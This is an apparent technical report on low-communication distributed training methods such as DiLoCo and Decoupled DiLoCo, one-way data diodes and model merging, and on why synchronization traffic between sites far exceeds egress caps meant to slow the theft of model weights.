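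The methods also need more memory. A data-parallel site stores the weights and two Adam averages. A DiLoCo site also stores the last shared weights and the outer momentum, so it holds five model-sized sets of numbers instead of three. With fragments, most of the extra data can stay in ordinary computer memory until its fragment is synchronized. For a 100-billion-weight model, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues put the additional memory needed on the AI chips at about 2%.

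### Decoupled DiLoCo

In Streaming DiLoCo, the sites still wait for one another to synchronize, so a slow site delays the others and a failed one can stop the run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence. In its system, several groups of chips, called learners, each train their own copy of the model, while a central "syncer" holds the shared weights and the outer momentum. The syncer runs on ordinary processors because its arithmetic is simple.

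Google's experiments used 24 fragments and $H = 24$, so one fragment is due at every step. Training and synchronization run at the same time:

1. After each step, every learner sends the syncer a short report. It states how many steps the learner has taken, and how many tokens it has processed, since it last received each fragment.
2. The syncer waits until a minimum number of learners have reported. This number is the quorum, $K$, and in most experiments it was one.
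3. If time allows, the syncer waits a little longer so that more learners can take part. This extra wait is the grace window.
4. The syncer pulls the fragment's current weights from every learner that has reported.
5. It compares these weights with its own copy from the previous round, which gives an outer gradient for each learner. It merges the outer gradients and applies the outer optimizer.
6. It sends the updated weights to the learners, and each learner overwrites its own version of the fragment.

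Learners keep training throughout. The whole exchange has to fit into $\tau$ steps, and Google set $\tau$ to two. The time to spare is

$$\xi_{\text{slack}} = \tau\,\xi_{\text{step}} - (\xi_{\text{quorum}} + \xi_{\text{sync}})$$

and the grace window can use part of it. With 10-second steps, the exchange has 20 seconds. If the quorum took 2 seconds and synchronization 10, there would be 8 seconds of slack.

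A test with two generations of Google's chips showed why the grace window matters. The slowest learner was 18% slower than the fastest even before the researchers added further random variation. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the chips did useful work 84% of the time, and the 2-billion-weight model averaged 54.4 on text tests and 37.6 on vision tests. With a quorum of one and no grace window, the chips never waited, but the syncer often received updates from only one learner at a time, and the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7. Adding the grace window raised them to 55.3 and 37.0 without making the chips wait.

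The merge in step 5 gives more weight to learners that have processed more tokens, and to those that needed fewer steps to do so. Outer gradients from different learners are nearly perpendicular, so if $M$ of them have the same length, their plain average is shorter by a factor of about $\sqrt{M}$. To correct for this, Google averages the lengths and the directions separately. With 16 learners, separate averaging raised the average vision score from 28.2 to 33.6.

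Google designed the system mainly to cope with hardware failures. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds across the cluster. They measured goodput, the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful training. Goodput was 88% with eight learners and 58% for a data-parallel run that could drop failed chips and continue, as Google's Gemini 2.5 run did. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% with 27%, the simulated result for data parallelism without that ability, but the 58% is the fairer comparison.

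### Weights in transit

DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo exchange outer gradients, but in Decoupled DiLoCo the learners send their weights to the syncer and receive updated weights back. One fragment of the model moves at every step, so after 24 steps a full copy has traveled in each direction.

Whether those weights travel between sites depends on where the syncer runs. Google splits the syncer into shards, one per learner. If each shard runs at the same site as its learner, the weights stay within the site and the shards exchange outer gradients over the long link. The 4-bit compression that Google tested applies to this exchange. If the whole syncer runs at one site, the other sites must send their weights there. If the syncer for the trillion-weight model ran entirely at site A and the weights stayed at 16 bits, site B would send and receive 67 gigabits per second instead of 17.

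A failure can require a much larger transfer. After a short interruption, a learner resumes with slightly outdated weights and catches up as new fragments arrive. After a long one, it needs a fresh copy of the model:

1. The returning learner connects to the syncer and waits for the next updated fragment, which carries a time stamp.
2. It sends this time stamp to a healthy learner, its peer.
3. Once the peer has received the same update, it sends back a copy of its weights and its Adam state.
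4. Meanwhile the returning learner stores any further updates from the syncer. When the copy is complete, it applies them and rejoins the run.

The weights and the two Adam averages together are about three times the size of the model. For the trillion-weight model, that is 6 TB if every number takes 16 bits, and more if the Adam averages are stored at higher precision. The data goes only from the peer to the returning learner, and it crosses the long link if the two are at different sites.

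Google allows a recovery to take up to $H$ steps before it delays the rest of the system. For the trillion-weight model, that means moving 6 TB in 240 seconds, or 200 gigabits per second on top of the normal traffic. With 17 gigabits per second to spare, the transfer would take about 48 minutes. Recoveries would be slow if a developer sized the link for synchronization alone.

New learners can also join in the middle of a run, for instance when chips elsewhere are idle overnight. Each one receives a full copy of the weights and optimizer state, through the same procedure used after a failure. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a run with four permanent learners and twelve more that were available for half of the computation. It finished in 62% of the original time.

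### Bandwidth in simulations and in a real run

Google's most widely quoted bandwidth comparison is 198 gigabits per second for data parallelism against 0.84 for Decoupled DiLoCo. Both figures come from a simulation of a 5-billion-weight model trained across eight data centers, with one-second steps and the chips computing 95% of the time. The lower figure assumes 4-bit values and rises to 3.3 with 16-bit values.

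The figure of 0.84 gigabits per second looks somewhat optimistic. Five billion values at 4 bits make 20 gigabits. Each site in a ring of eight sends 1.75 times that amount per full update, or about 1.5 gigabits per second when spread over 24 seconds. The difference may arise because two fragments are always in transit and the simulator lets each use the whole link. Even at 1.5 gigabits per second, the method would need less than a hundredth of the bandwidth that data parallelism does.

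Google also trained a 12-billion-weight model across the United States, with eight learners spread over the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains. Douillard writes that the run used 2 to 5 gigabits per second of long-distance capacity, which existing connections between data centers can often supply. Each step took about as long as it did with all learners in one data center. Data parallelism over the same connections was more than 20 times slower, according to the announcement.

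Douillard, Rush and colleagues call this comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone running data parallelism at scale would arrange more bandwidth first. The run does show that the method works over real long-distance connections. They report only the run's speed, so the evidence on quality comes from other experiments.

### How far can the updates shrink?

Four bits per value seems to be close to the limit of simple rounding. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 2-billion-weight model on 26 billion tokens, with simulated hardware failures, and varied the precision of the outer gradients:

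| Bits per value | Change in validation loss | Average text score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | – | 55.4 |
| 4 | +0.09% | 55.3 |
| 2 | +32% | 42.6 |
| 1 | +83% | 37.3 |

The average vision score fell from 36.6 to 34.4 at 4 bits and to zero at 1 bit. Most of the drop at 4 bits came from one test, on which scores also varied widely between other runs of this size.

In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated four sites that exchange updates with a central hub over long-distance fiber. Most of the results come from a network of only 22,000 weights, trained until it stopped improving. Compared with a perfect link, sending 5 bits per value raised the final loss by 0.4%, and sending 4 bits raised it by 1.8%. Missing 2% of the exchanges raised the loss by about 0.8%, which is within the margin of error.

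Compressing each value from 16 bits to 5 tripled the number of values that one wavelength of light could carry over a 1,000 km link, to 158 billion per second. At that rate, a single wavelength could deliver an update for the trillion-weight model in about six seconds. Relaxing the usual requirement that a link work 99.999% of the time increased the rate by only another 6%.

Rounding can raise the loss if the sites and the hub don't all apply the same rounded numbers. In Reddy's simulation, the hub at first applied the exact version of each update while the sites applied the 4-bit version. The hub's and sites' copies of the model slowly drifted apart, and after 640 rounds the loss was 86% higher than with a perfect link. The extra loss disappeared when the hub also applied the 4-bit version.

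Some bits also matter far more than others. The code groups values in blocks of 32 that share a scale, so an error in the scale distorts all 32. In a test with a 70-million-weight language model, flipping one in a million scale bits ruined the run, although the model tolerated errors in 1% of the other bits.

The same language model did as well with 1 bit per value as with a perfect link, but the test covered only the first 340 rounds, before the model had done most of its learning. Early success is poor evidence that a code will work for a whole run, since the 1-bit code failed on the small network once Reddy trained that network to completion, and Google's 1-bit run failed too.

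Sites can also send only some of the values. In Sparta, which Douillard, Donchev and colleagues describe as related work, the sites frequently exchange a small random part of the model. If the sites of the trillion-weight model exchanged a random 1% of the weights at every step, at 16 bits each, they would send 20 GB every 10 seconds. That is 16 gigabits per second, almost the same as in the 4-bit example. They could choose the weights with a shared random sequence, so they wouldn't need to send a list of positions.

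A site could instead send only the largest values in its outer gradient (top-k selection). It must also send each value's position, which takes about 8 bits when it keeps 1% of the values. With 4 bits for the value, an update for the trillion-weight model would be about 15 GB instead of 500 GB.

The difficulty is preserving the model's quality. On a 500-million-weight model, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues found that setting part of each outer gradient to zero gave clearly worse results than 4-bit rounding, especially when they chose the values to zero at random. They didn't test error feedback, a common remedy in which a site saves the values it left out and adds them to its next update.

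### Effects on model quality

Charles and colleagues made the most careful comparison of DiLoCo with data parallelism. They tuned each method separately on models of 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, with $H = 30$, then used the trends to choose settings for models of 4 billion and 10 billion weights. In the table, a negative number means DiLoCo reached a lower loss than data parallelism.

| Model size | DiLoCo, 1 copy | DiLoCo, 2 copies | DiLoCo, 4 copies |
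|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | –0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | –0.4% | –0.1% | +0.3% |
| 10 billion | –0.19% | –0.19% | +0.29% |

DiLoCo's disadvantage shrinks as models grow to 2.4 billion weights, and it disappears when training uses two copies of the model. The 10-billion-weight model fits this pattern with two copies but shows no further improvement with four.

The one-copy column shows that a single copy beats data parallelism at every size, even though it has no other copy to exchange updates with. So the outer momentum improves training by itself, and a data-parallel run could use it too. Compared with this stronger single-copy baseline, splitting the 10-billion-weight model between two sites did not measurably raise the loss, and splitting it among four raised it by about 0.5%.

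Charles and colleagues also found that long intervals between synchronizations degrade large models less than small ones, and that the best outer learning rate depends on the number of copies and on $H$ but hardly at all on model size. Developers can therefore tune this rate on small models, which is useful because repeating a frontier run with different settings is too expensive.

The main test of Decoupled DiLoCo trained a 5-billion-weight model on one trillion tokens. Without hardware failures, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8 on seven text tests and 58.8 on vision tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for data parallelism. Under the simulated failures of a 1.2-million-chip cluster, it still scored 69.8 on text.

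In shorter runs, Decoupled DiLoCo scored lower than data parallelism on vision. The gap was 47.2 to 49.3 for a 5-billion-weight model trained on 72 billion tokens, and 55.3 to 56.2 for a 9-billion-weight model trained on 141 billion. More training seems to close the gap. On a 2-billion-weight model, Decoupled DiLoCo was behind on both text and vision after 26 billion tokens and ahead on both after 1.3 trillion. Frontier models train for a long time, so the results from longer runs are probably more relevant.

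In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) reached a less favorable conclusion. They applied DiLoCo to nanochat, a small open-source program for training a chatbot from start to finish, and got a worse model than with data parallelism. Their result raised the possibility that DiLoCo damages a model in ways that appear only in post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

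Douillard, Rush and colleagues reply that the nanochat model was already behind after pretraining, and that post-training doesn't close such a gap. They put their own 5-billion-weight models through the same short post-training program. Decoupled DiLoCo scored 35.4 on grade-school mathematics, against 23.8 for data parallelism. On a general knowledge test, Decoupled DiLoCo scored lower, with 18.6 against 21.4. The two scored within about a point of each other on multilingual and coding tests.

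These results are evidence against general damage in post-training, but they can't show whether small differences exist. A second Decoupled DiLoCo model, trained with simulated failures, scored only 28.7 in mathematics. The nanochat result still suggests that a straightforward implementation can do worse than Google's carefully tuned one.

Low-communication methods have also produced larger models. Douillard, Rush and colleagues list several methods related to DiLoCo, including DiLoCoX, a version for large models on decentralized clusters, and the method behind Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-weight model pretrained over the internet. But Google's direct comparisons with data parallelism only go up to about 10 billion weights, a hundredth the size of the trillion-weight model.

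## Can one model be trained across sites over one-way links?

Low-communication methods reduce how much data the sites exchange, but each site still has to send and receive. If joint training could work with data flowing in only one direction, a data diode could protect the link.

### One diode between two sites

Suppose a diode points from site A to site B. B can use A's gradients, but A trains as if B didn't exist.

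Suppose, for example, that a model has a single weight, $w$, and that A's data fits best at $w = 0$ and B's at $w = 10$, with gradients of $w$ at A and $w - 10$ at B. With a two-way link, the sites average these into $w - 5$, and both copies settle at 5, the best value for all the data. With the diode, A settles at 0. As it does, its gradient shrinks to zero, so B ends up averaging its own gradient with zeros and settles at 10. Each site ends where it would have if it had trained alone, even though B used every gradient that A sent.

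Once the copies differ, A computes its gradients for weights that don't match B's, and the diode keeps B from sending its copy to A. In practice the sites would probably train on random portions of the same data, so their training objectives would not conflict as they do in the toy model. But a large network has many sets of weights that work about equally well, and copies that drift apart can end up with different sets.

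B could prevent the drift by applying A's gradients and ignoring its own. It would then hold an exact, current copy of A's model, which is useful as a backup, but B's chips would contribute nothing to the training.

*Push-Pull Gradient Methods for Distributed Optimization in Networks* (Pu, Shi and colleagues, 2018) studies networks in which some links are one-way. Its proof that all sites reach the joint optimum assumes that at least one site can receive gradients from every other site and send its weights to every other site, directly or through intermediate sites. With a single diode from A to B, neither site qualifies, because B can't send weights to A and A can't receive gradients from B. The proof also covers only strongly convex problems, which have a single best solution, and training a neural network is not one of them. Whether or not the proof applies, a single diode fails because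 nothing A computes ever depends on B's data.

The condition allows networks made entirely of one-way links. Three sites could form a circle, with diodes from A to B, from B to C and from C to A, and run a ring all-reduce. Each site would still have one link in and one link out. For the trillion-weight model, each site would send about 2.7 TB per step.

### A synchronizer in the middle

Even with a central synchronizer, every site needs an uplink to send its weights or updates and a downlink to receive the merged result. The algorithms in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* let us work out what would happen if a diode blocked either link.

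If a site has no uplink, the syncer gets no reports from the site's learner and leaves that learner out of the merge. The learner still receives updated fragments and overwrites its own with them, so the results of its local training are lost within 24 steps.

A learner without a downlink drifts away from the others, while the syncer gives it more and more influence. The merge favors learners that have processed many tokens, and a learner resets its token count only when an update arrives. After 240 steps without an update, the learner would have about ten times as much influence as one that had gone 24 steps, even though its weights would match the others' least.

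Random bit errors can make the copies drift apart even when the downlink works. In Reddy's simulation, these errors raised the loss by 0.8% after 40 rounds and by 28.6% after 640, compared with a perfect link. When the hub sent out an exact copy of its weights every ten rounds, the difference after 640 rounds was 0.9%, within the margin of error.

### Two diodes in opposite directions

A second diode, pointing the other way, restores the missing path. Governments use this arrangement to connect networks with different levels of secrecy. In *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cybersecurity agency, recommends a physically separate path for each direction. A common design uses two diodes, with servers on either side that filter the data.

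The pair of diodes is safer than an ordinary cable, over which an intruder can log in to a distant machine, run commands and see the results. A diode doesn't carry the replies this requires. The server in front of it ends the incoming connection, extracts the contents and sends them across using a simpler protocol that requires no reply. According to *Diodes* (2025), part of the security manual of GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, this makes it much harder for an attacker to break in and take data out by the same path.

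The training software at each site could send its gradient through one diode and receive the other site's gradient through the second. The sender couldn't detect lost packets, but it could send redundant data from which the receiver can rebuild them. Otherwise the receiver would have to request the missing data over the opposite diode, which would bring back some of the interaction that the diodes removed.

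Even with the diodes, each site still sends 2 TB every 10 seconds under data parallelism. GCSB advises agencies to monitor how much data crosses a diode, since a sudden change can be a sign of an attack, but a thief who sent the weights in place of one gradient wouldn't change the volume on this link. The Australian agency also lists, among the main threats to such connections, malicious software that enters by the inbound path and leaks data by the outbound one, and two opposed diodes leave both paths open.

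### What a second site can do across one diode

Several ways of using a second site do work with a single diode. In the table, the diode points from A to B.

| Arrangement | What A sends | What A holds at the end | What B holds at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trains, B receives checkpoints | All the weights, once per checkpoint | The whole model | The whole model |
| A prepares data, B trains | Training data | No protected weights | The whole model |
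| A and B train different layers | Activations at every step, then A's layers | The first layers | The whole model |
| A and B train separate models or experts | A's model or expert, once | The starting model and A's own work | The whole model |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. If A trains alone and sends its checkpoints to B, then B can test the model or run it for users. Sending a 2 TB checkpoint once a day takes an average of 0.19 gigabits per second. Because A does all the training, the model is as good as one from a single site, but B adds no computing power to the training. The diode also does little to keep A's weights secret, because it blocks only data going from B to A, and a complete copy of the model leaves A every day.

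When A only prepares data, the diode does protect the weights. A can collect and filter text, or generate new text with an openly available model, and B trains behind the diode. Each training step uses ten million tokens at 4 bytes each, or 40 MB. That comes to 32 megabits per second, one fifty-thousandth of the data-parallel traffic. Model quality doesn't suffer, but B still needs the electricity for all the training. B also has to screen what arrives, since a diode doesn't block malicious data. Reinforcement learning fits this arrangement less well because the model learns from its own attempts at a task, so a site that generates those attempts needs recent weights.

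Splitting a model by layers normally requires traffic in both directions, but a method called local learning removes the need for traffic from site B back to site A. A's layers get a small prediction head, which predicts the next token from A's activations, and they train on that head's errors. A also sends the activations to B, whose layers train on them as usual. When training ends, A sends its layers to B, which then has the complete model.

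*SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested local learning on models of 340 million to 2 billion weights, each trained on 15 billion tokens. In the strictly one-way version, a 1.3-billion-weight model split into two parts reached a perplexity of 22.73, compared with 21.61 for ordinary training. Its average score on six language tests was 43.8, compared with 45.9. The perplexity gap was about 5% both at this size and at 340 million weights, so there is no sign yet that it closes as models grow. The auxiliary heads added 11 to 13% to the computation.

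SOLO itself narrows the gap to 3% by giving the earlier layers a regularly refreshed copy of the model's final layer, which converts activations into predictions. In the two-site case, B would have to send that copy to A. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this is "still a backward channel", but it would carry little data. With a width of 16,384 and the 32,000-token vocabulary in their example, the final layer would be about 1 GB, or a two-thousandth of the trillion-weight model, and B wouldn't have to send it at every step.

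There may be a limit to how well strictly one-way training can work. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a proof by Allen-Zhu and Li that, for restricted classes of functions, training layer by layer can't match training all the layers together, because the earlier layers correct their errors only when they train jointly with the later ones.

### Training separately and merging once

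Sites can also train separate models and combine them at the end. *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan et al., 2022) describes a method in which a developer trains a seed model and copies it to several sites. Each site trains its copy on a different kind of text, such as legal or scientific writing, without contacting the others, then sends the trained model to a merging site. That site can keep all the models and combine their predictions (an ensemble), or average their weights into one model.

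In the main experiments, half of the training went into the seed and half into eight specialized copies of it. With 1.3 billion weights per copy, the ensemble reached an average perplexity of 14.6 on 16 kinds of text, compared with 16.3 for one jointly trained model with the same number of updates. But the ensemble had 10.4 billion weights in total, eight times as many as the joint model.

An average of the copies is the same size as the joint model, so comparing them is fairer. On the eight kinds of text used in training, a plain average had a perplexity of 18.0, much worse than the 14.2 of joint training. Weighting the average toward the copies most relevant to the text lowered the perplexity to 13.4. But this requires a different average for each kind of text, so it produces several models rather than one.

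The method also depends on seed training and on how the developer divides the data. Averaging copies that had no seed training gave perplexities in the thousands. When each copy trained on a random portion of the data instead of its own specialty, the ensemble's perplexity was 18.9, worse than joint training. Data-parallel sites normally train on random portions, so a developer switching to Branch-Train-Merge would also have to divide the data differently.

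FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), limits the drift by keeping most of the model fixed. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed it for organizations that can't share their data, such as hospitals, but its traffic would also suit a diode:

1. Ai2 trains a 7-billion-weight model on one trillion tokens of public text and gives every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner adds an expert, a second version of the model's feed-forward layers, and trains it on 50 billion tokens of private data. The public expert and the attention layers stay frozen, so all the owners' experts learn to work with the same public model.
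3. The owner also trains a short list of numbers for the router, the component that chooses experts for each token. The list represents the kind of text that the expert suits.
4. Each owner sends the expert and the list once, and the merging site puts all the experts side by side in a single mixture of experts. It can then tune the router briefly on public text.

The full model has eight experts and 37 billion weights. That works out at about 4.3 billion weights for each added expert, or 8.6 GB to send. Shi and colleagues compared a smaller version, with four experts, with other methods on 24 tasks:

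| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Branch-Train-Merge ensemble | 43.4 |
| Joint training, same computation, half the data | 46.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same data, twice the computation | 51.5 |

For a developer who spreads training out for lack of electricity, the most relevant comparison is the one with equal computation, in which FlexOlmo scored slightly higher than joint training. The frozen public model seems to matter a great deal, since the score was 38.8 without it as an anchor during expert training. But most of the training took place before the owners began training separately. In the full version, the public model accounts for one trillion of about 1.4 trillion tokens, so these results don't show how well the method would work if the sites trained separately from an early stage.

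Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended this approach to the later stages of training, using separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The merged model scored 49.1 overall, compared with 50.5 for a single model retrained on everything, but it was well behind on code, at 49.9 against 59.6. Simply averaging the weights of separate models after long specialized training produced what Morrison and colleagues call "a nearly non-functional model", with a score of 6.5.

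Some joint training at the merging site can help the experts work together. Morrison and colleagues trained their router on 5% of the instruction data from all the domains, and *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) finetunes the entire merged model. Both methods work over a diode, since the extra data also travels to the merging site.

The seed model is harder to accommodate because every contributing site needs a copy. Ai2's seed was public, but a frontier developer's seed would have received half or more of the training and would be worth stealing. If the merging site trained the seed, it would have to send copies out. If A trained it and sent it inward, nothing would leave the merging site, but A would need strong protection too.

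Merging repeatedly works better than merging once. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, averaged a mathematics model with a coding model and found that mathematics accuracy fell from about 85% to below 50% as the coding model's share of the average grew. Part of their remedy was to train each model on some of the other's data, which sites could also do across a diode. They also merged in several rounds, starting each from the last merged model, and got better results than with a single merge. The data mix also changed between rounds, so the improvement may not come entirely from restarting from the merged model. Separate sites would need the merged weights sent back to them for every new round. With rounds of a few hundred steps, the procedure would look much like DiLoCo.

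If several sites train one shared model and each keeps learning from the others' data, synchronization must be two-way. A developer can still use several sites over one-way links, but the sites can no longer all learn from each other, and in most tests so far the model has lost some quality.

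## How does synchronization traffic compare with a limit meant to stop weight theft?

Joint training requires every site to send data as well as receive it. An egress limit can allow some outgoing data, but only if the amount is small compared with the weights.

### Why size protects the weights

Suppose everything leaving a group of servers passes over one connection that carries at most 100 GB a day. An intruder who controls every server behind that connection would still need at least 20 days to copy out the trillion-weight model, which takes up 2 TB. The limit works whether or not anyone has noticed the intruder. But the company's legitimate traffic also has to fit under the limit, including the text it sends to customers, which is its main product.

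Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, estimate that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model takes up about 1 TB. A limit just high enough for the text would then let a thief take the model in a day, in the worst case. The text estimate looks low, because the paper's own inputs give 4 TB a day. The researchers start from about one trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and assume that each token takes 2 bytes, that half the tokens are output, and that OpenAI produces four times as much output as OpenRouter. At 4 TB a day, a thief could take the model in six hours.

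The worst case assumes that the thief uses the whole connection, but then customers would stop getting answers and someone would notice. A thief who wants to stay hidden has to send data more slowly. Rinberg and colleagues therefore treat the limit as a way to gain time for detection and response. It fails if the thief can take the whole model at once, because the weights are gone before anyone can react to the alarm.

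A 2024 proposal, which later work builds on, was to compress the model's output text so that the limit can be lower. A weaker model, whose theft the company could tolerate, runs on both sides of the limit and predicts each next token. The servers then send only corrections to its predictions, so a predictable token adds almost no traffic. In the proposal's example, a 100 TB model writes a 100,000-token book for every person on Earth. At an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, all eight billion books would come to 10 TB, a tenth of the model's size. The proposal's author gave the scheme only about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the data center in person.

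Rinberg and colleagues used a small language model to compress logs of real chatbot conversations to 18% of their size, and versions tuned to particular subjects compressed them to 9%. They estimate that this would lengthen a one-day theft of the weights to about ten days. Asking the large model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible gave about 20 days on mathematics and coding problems. In their most extreme scheme, a small model outside the limit sends the large one ten yes-or-no questions and then revises its own answer, so only ten bits leave the servers. That would give 250 days if it always worked, but on harder tests it closed only 7 to 38% of the gap between the two models.

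A traffic limit protects only weights that are large compared with the traffic it must allow. Rinberg and colleagues also consider a team that runs a public model with a private add-on of 10 to 200 megabytes. The team's normal traffic is about 0.7 GB a day, so a limit that allowed it would let a thief take the add-on in under eight hours.

### Anthropic's limits and the SL5 cap

Anthropic adopted egress limits in May 2025 as part of ASL-3, its stricter tier of protections. In its full report on those protections, Anthropic describes the limits as preliminary and more experimental than the other measures it highlights. Introducing them had already forced the company to trace how data leaves its systems, which helped it detect intrusions. It expected to lower the rates over time and saw the limits as preparation for possibly having to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection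 to the outside.

The limits have stayed in place since. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists them first among ten notable controls and says that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that they are still on the list in the company's August report and that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls. At the end of that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported a stricter rule, under which its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. A synchronization link would need an explicit and very large exception to that rule. In October, Anthropic reported that it had prototyped its main workflows under extreme security and investigated which systems would take longest to change for air-gapped operation.

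Anthropic does not appear to have published the rates it allows or said whether they apply between training sites. Its ASL-3 protections also do not cover attacks by states that target the company specifically, the attackers the SL5 draft is written for. Thiergart and colleagues describe an operation comparable to a thousand experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion.

The draft, which adapts NIST's catalog of security controls, puts its cap in control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration". Each organization sets the rate according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The draft also includes monitoring, traffic analysis and searches for hidden messages, with the cap as the last resort if they fail.

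Because the control assumes that outputs are much smaller than the model, Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to keep them small. An organization can put the systems that need the most data inside the enclave, remove the model's reasoning from its answers, or combine many results into one. It can also have the protected model write only a high-level plan for an experiment and let weaker models outside carry it out. These methods work because the people and programs outside need only a conclusion, but the other site in a shared training run needs a change for every weight, or at least for enough of them to keep the two copies of the model in sync.

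### The cap for the trillion-weight model

Suppose the developer wants theft to take a year, a reasonable target against an attacker who is willing to work for years and may go unnoticed. The model's 2 TB of weights is 16 trillion bits, and a year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the cap must be about **0.5 megabits per second**. This allows 5.5 GB a day, enough for training logs, test results and a great deal of text.

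Data parallelism needs 1.6 terabits per second, about 3.2 million times the cap, so each site would use up its yearly allowance in one ten-second step.

The same comparison works for any model. Let $M$ be the size of the copy that a thief wants and $T$ the time that theft should take. The cap is then $M/T$. If the sites send a full update of size $U$ every $t$ seconds, the average traffic is $U/t$, and

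$$\frac{\text{traffic}}{\text{cap}} = \frac{U/t}{M/T} = \frac{U}{M}\cdot\frac{T}{t}$$

When updates and weights have the same precision, $U$ equals $M$. **The ratio of synchronization traffic to the cap is then $T/t$, the time that theft should take divided by the time between full exchanges.** If theft should take one year and a full exchange happens every 240 seconds, the ratio is 31,536,000 divided by 240, or about 131,000.

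In training, the ratio of synchronization traffic to the limit does not depend on the model's size, because a model ten times larger has a limit ten times higher but also sends ten times as much data. When a company serves customers, a larger model makes the limit easier to meet, because the limit grows with the weights while the answers need not get longer.

Adding sites doesn't help a training run stay under the limit either, because it increases the traffic each site sends. With two sites, each sends one model's worth of data per exchange, and that amount rises toward two models' worth as more sites join. By contrast, a company that answers customers from ten data centers instead of one sends about a tenth as much text from each.

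Ordinary chatbot traffic would also exceed a one-year cap. By Rinberg and colleagues' figures, a company sends out text equal in size to one model's weights each day, so its traffic is 365 times the cap before compression and roughly 36 times after a tenfold reduction. A developer can keep this traffic out of the training enclave by serving customers from other sites, but it can't do the same with synchronization traffic, because the training itself produces it. Even the low-communication example with 4-bit values sends 180 TB a day in each direction, 180 times Rinberg and colleagues' estimate for all of OpenAI's text.

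### Compressed weights and sparse updates

A thief doesn't need the weights at full precision. Companies can run large models at 8 or even 4 bits per weight, and at 4 bits the trillion-weight model shrinks to 0.5 TB. The developer has to lower the cap to about 0.13 megabits per second for that copy to take a year to send out. An intruder could also try to train a smaller imitation of the model inside the data center and steal that instead, but the training would tie up many chips for a long time and would be hard to hide.

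The sites can also compress their updates. With 4-bit updates every 240 seconds, the link carries 17 gigabits per second, about 33,000 times the cap for 16-bit weights. If the thief takes 4-bit weights, the ratio goes back to 131,000. Compression helps with chatbot answers because text shrinks much further than weights do. Updates don't, at least with simple rounding, since Google's test models got much worse when the outer gradients had fewer than 4 bits per value.

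Sending only the largest 1% of values in each outer gradient (a sparse update) reduces the traffic further, to about 15 GB per update. The table compares the traffic of several methods with a one-year cap. The last two columns assume that the thief takes the weights at 16 bits and 4 bits, respectively.

| What each site sends | Average, each way | Times the cap, 16-bit theft | Times the cap, 4-bit theft |
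|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit gradient every 10 s | 1,600 Gbps | 3,200,000 | 12,600,000 |
| 16-bit update every 240 s | 67 Gbps | 131,000 | 526,000 |
| 4-bit update every 240 s | 17 Gbps | 33,000 | 131,000 |
| 16-bit update every 83 min | 3.2 Gbps | 6,300 | 25,000 |
| Largest 1%, every 240 s | 0.5 Gbps | 990 | 3,900 |
| Largest 1%, every 83 min | 0.024 Gbps | 47 | 190 |

The last row comes closest to the limit, but it combines two ways of reducing traffic that nobody appears to have tested together on a large model. Dropping values also hurt Google's test models more than rounding did.

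Under the one-year cap for 16-bit weights, the sites could exchange a 15 GB update only once every 2.7 days, or about every 24,000 steps. The longest interval in the first DiLoCo tests was 2,000 steps. A full 16-bit exchange would take a year, so a 100-day run would end before the first exchange finished.

### A shorter target

A developer who trusts its detection might settle for less than a year. The cap can then be higher, and the ratio falls in proportion:

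| Theft should take at least | Cap | Data parallelism exceeds it by | One 16-bit exchange every 240 s exceeds it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.5 Mbps | 3,200,000 times | 131,000 times |
| 30 days | 6.2 Mbps | 259,000 times | 10,800 times |
| One day | 185 Mbps | 8,640 times | 360 times |
| One hour | 4.4 Gbps | 360 times | 15 times |

When data centers synchronize every 240 seconds, their traffic fits under the limit only if the developer sets the limit high enough that the weights could be stolen in four minutes. With data parallelism, the limit has to allow theft in ten seconds. Detection comes too late to stop either theft.

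A thief who took over the whole link would interrupt training, but the interruption might not look suspicious. Large runs already stop for hardware faults several times an hour, as Google's Gemini 2.5 run did, so operators could mistake an extra ten-second pause for another fault.

Slower theft is harder to rule out. If the sites exchange a full update every 240 seconds at the same precision as the stolen copy, a thief who uses one part in 131,000 of the traffic can copy the whole model within a year. With 1% of the traffic, the theft takes under seven hours. Monitoring could replace the cap only if it detected misuse this small.

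### Where a cap still helps

A cap can still apply to every network connection out of the site except the synchronization link, which leaves the developer with one fast connection to defend. Logs, test results, software reports and administrators' connections can all share the 0.5 megabits per second. A thief who wants the model faster than that has to use the synchronization link or carry the model out physically.

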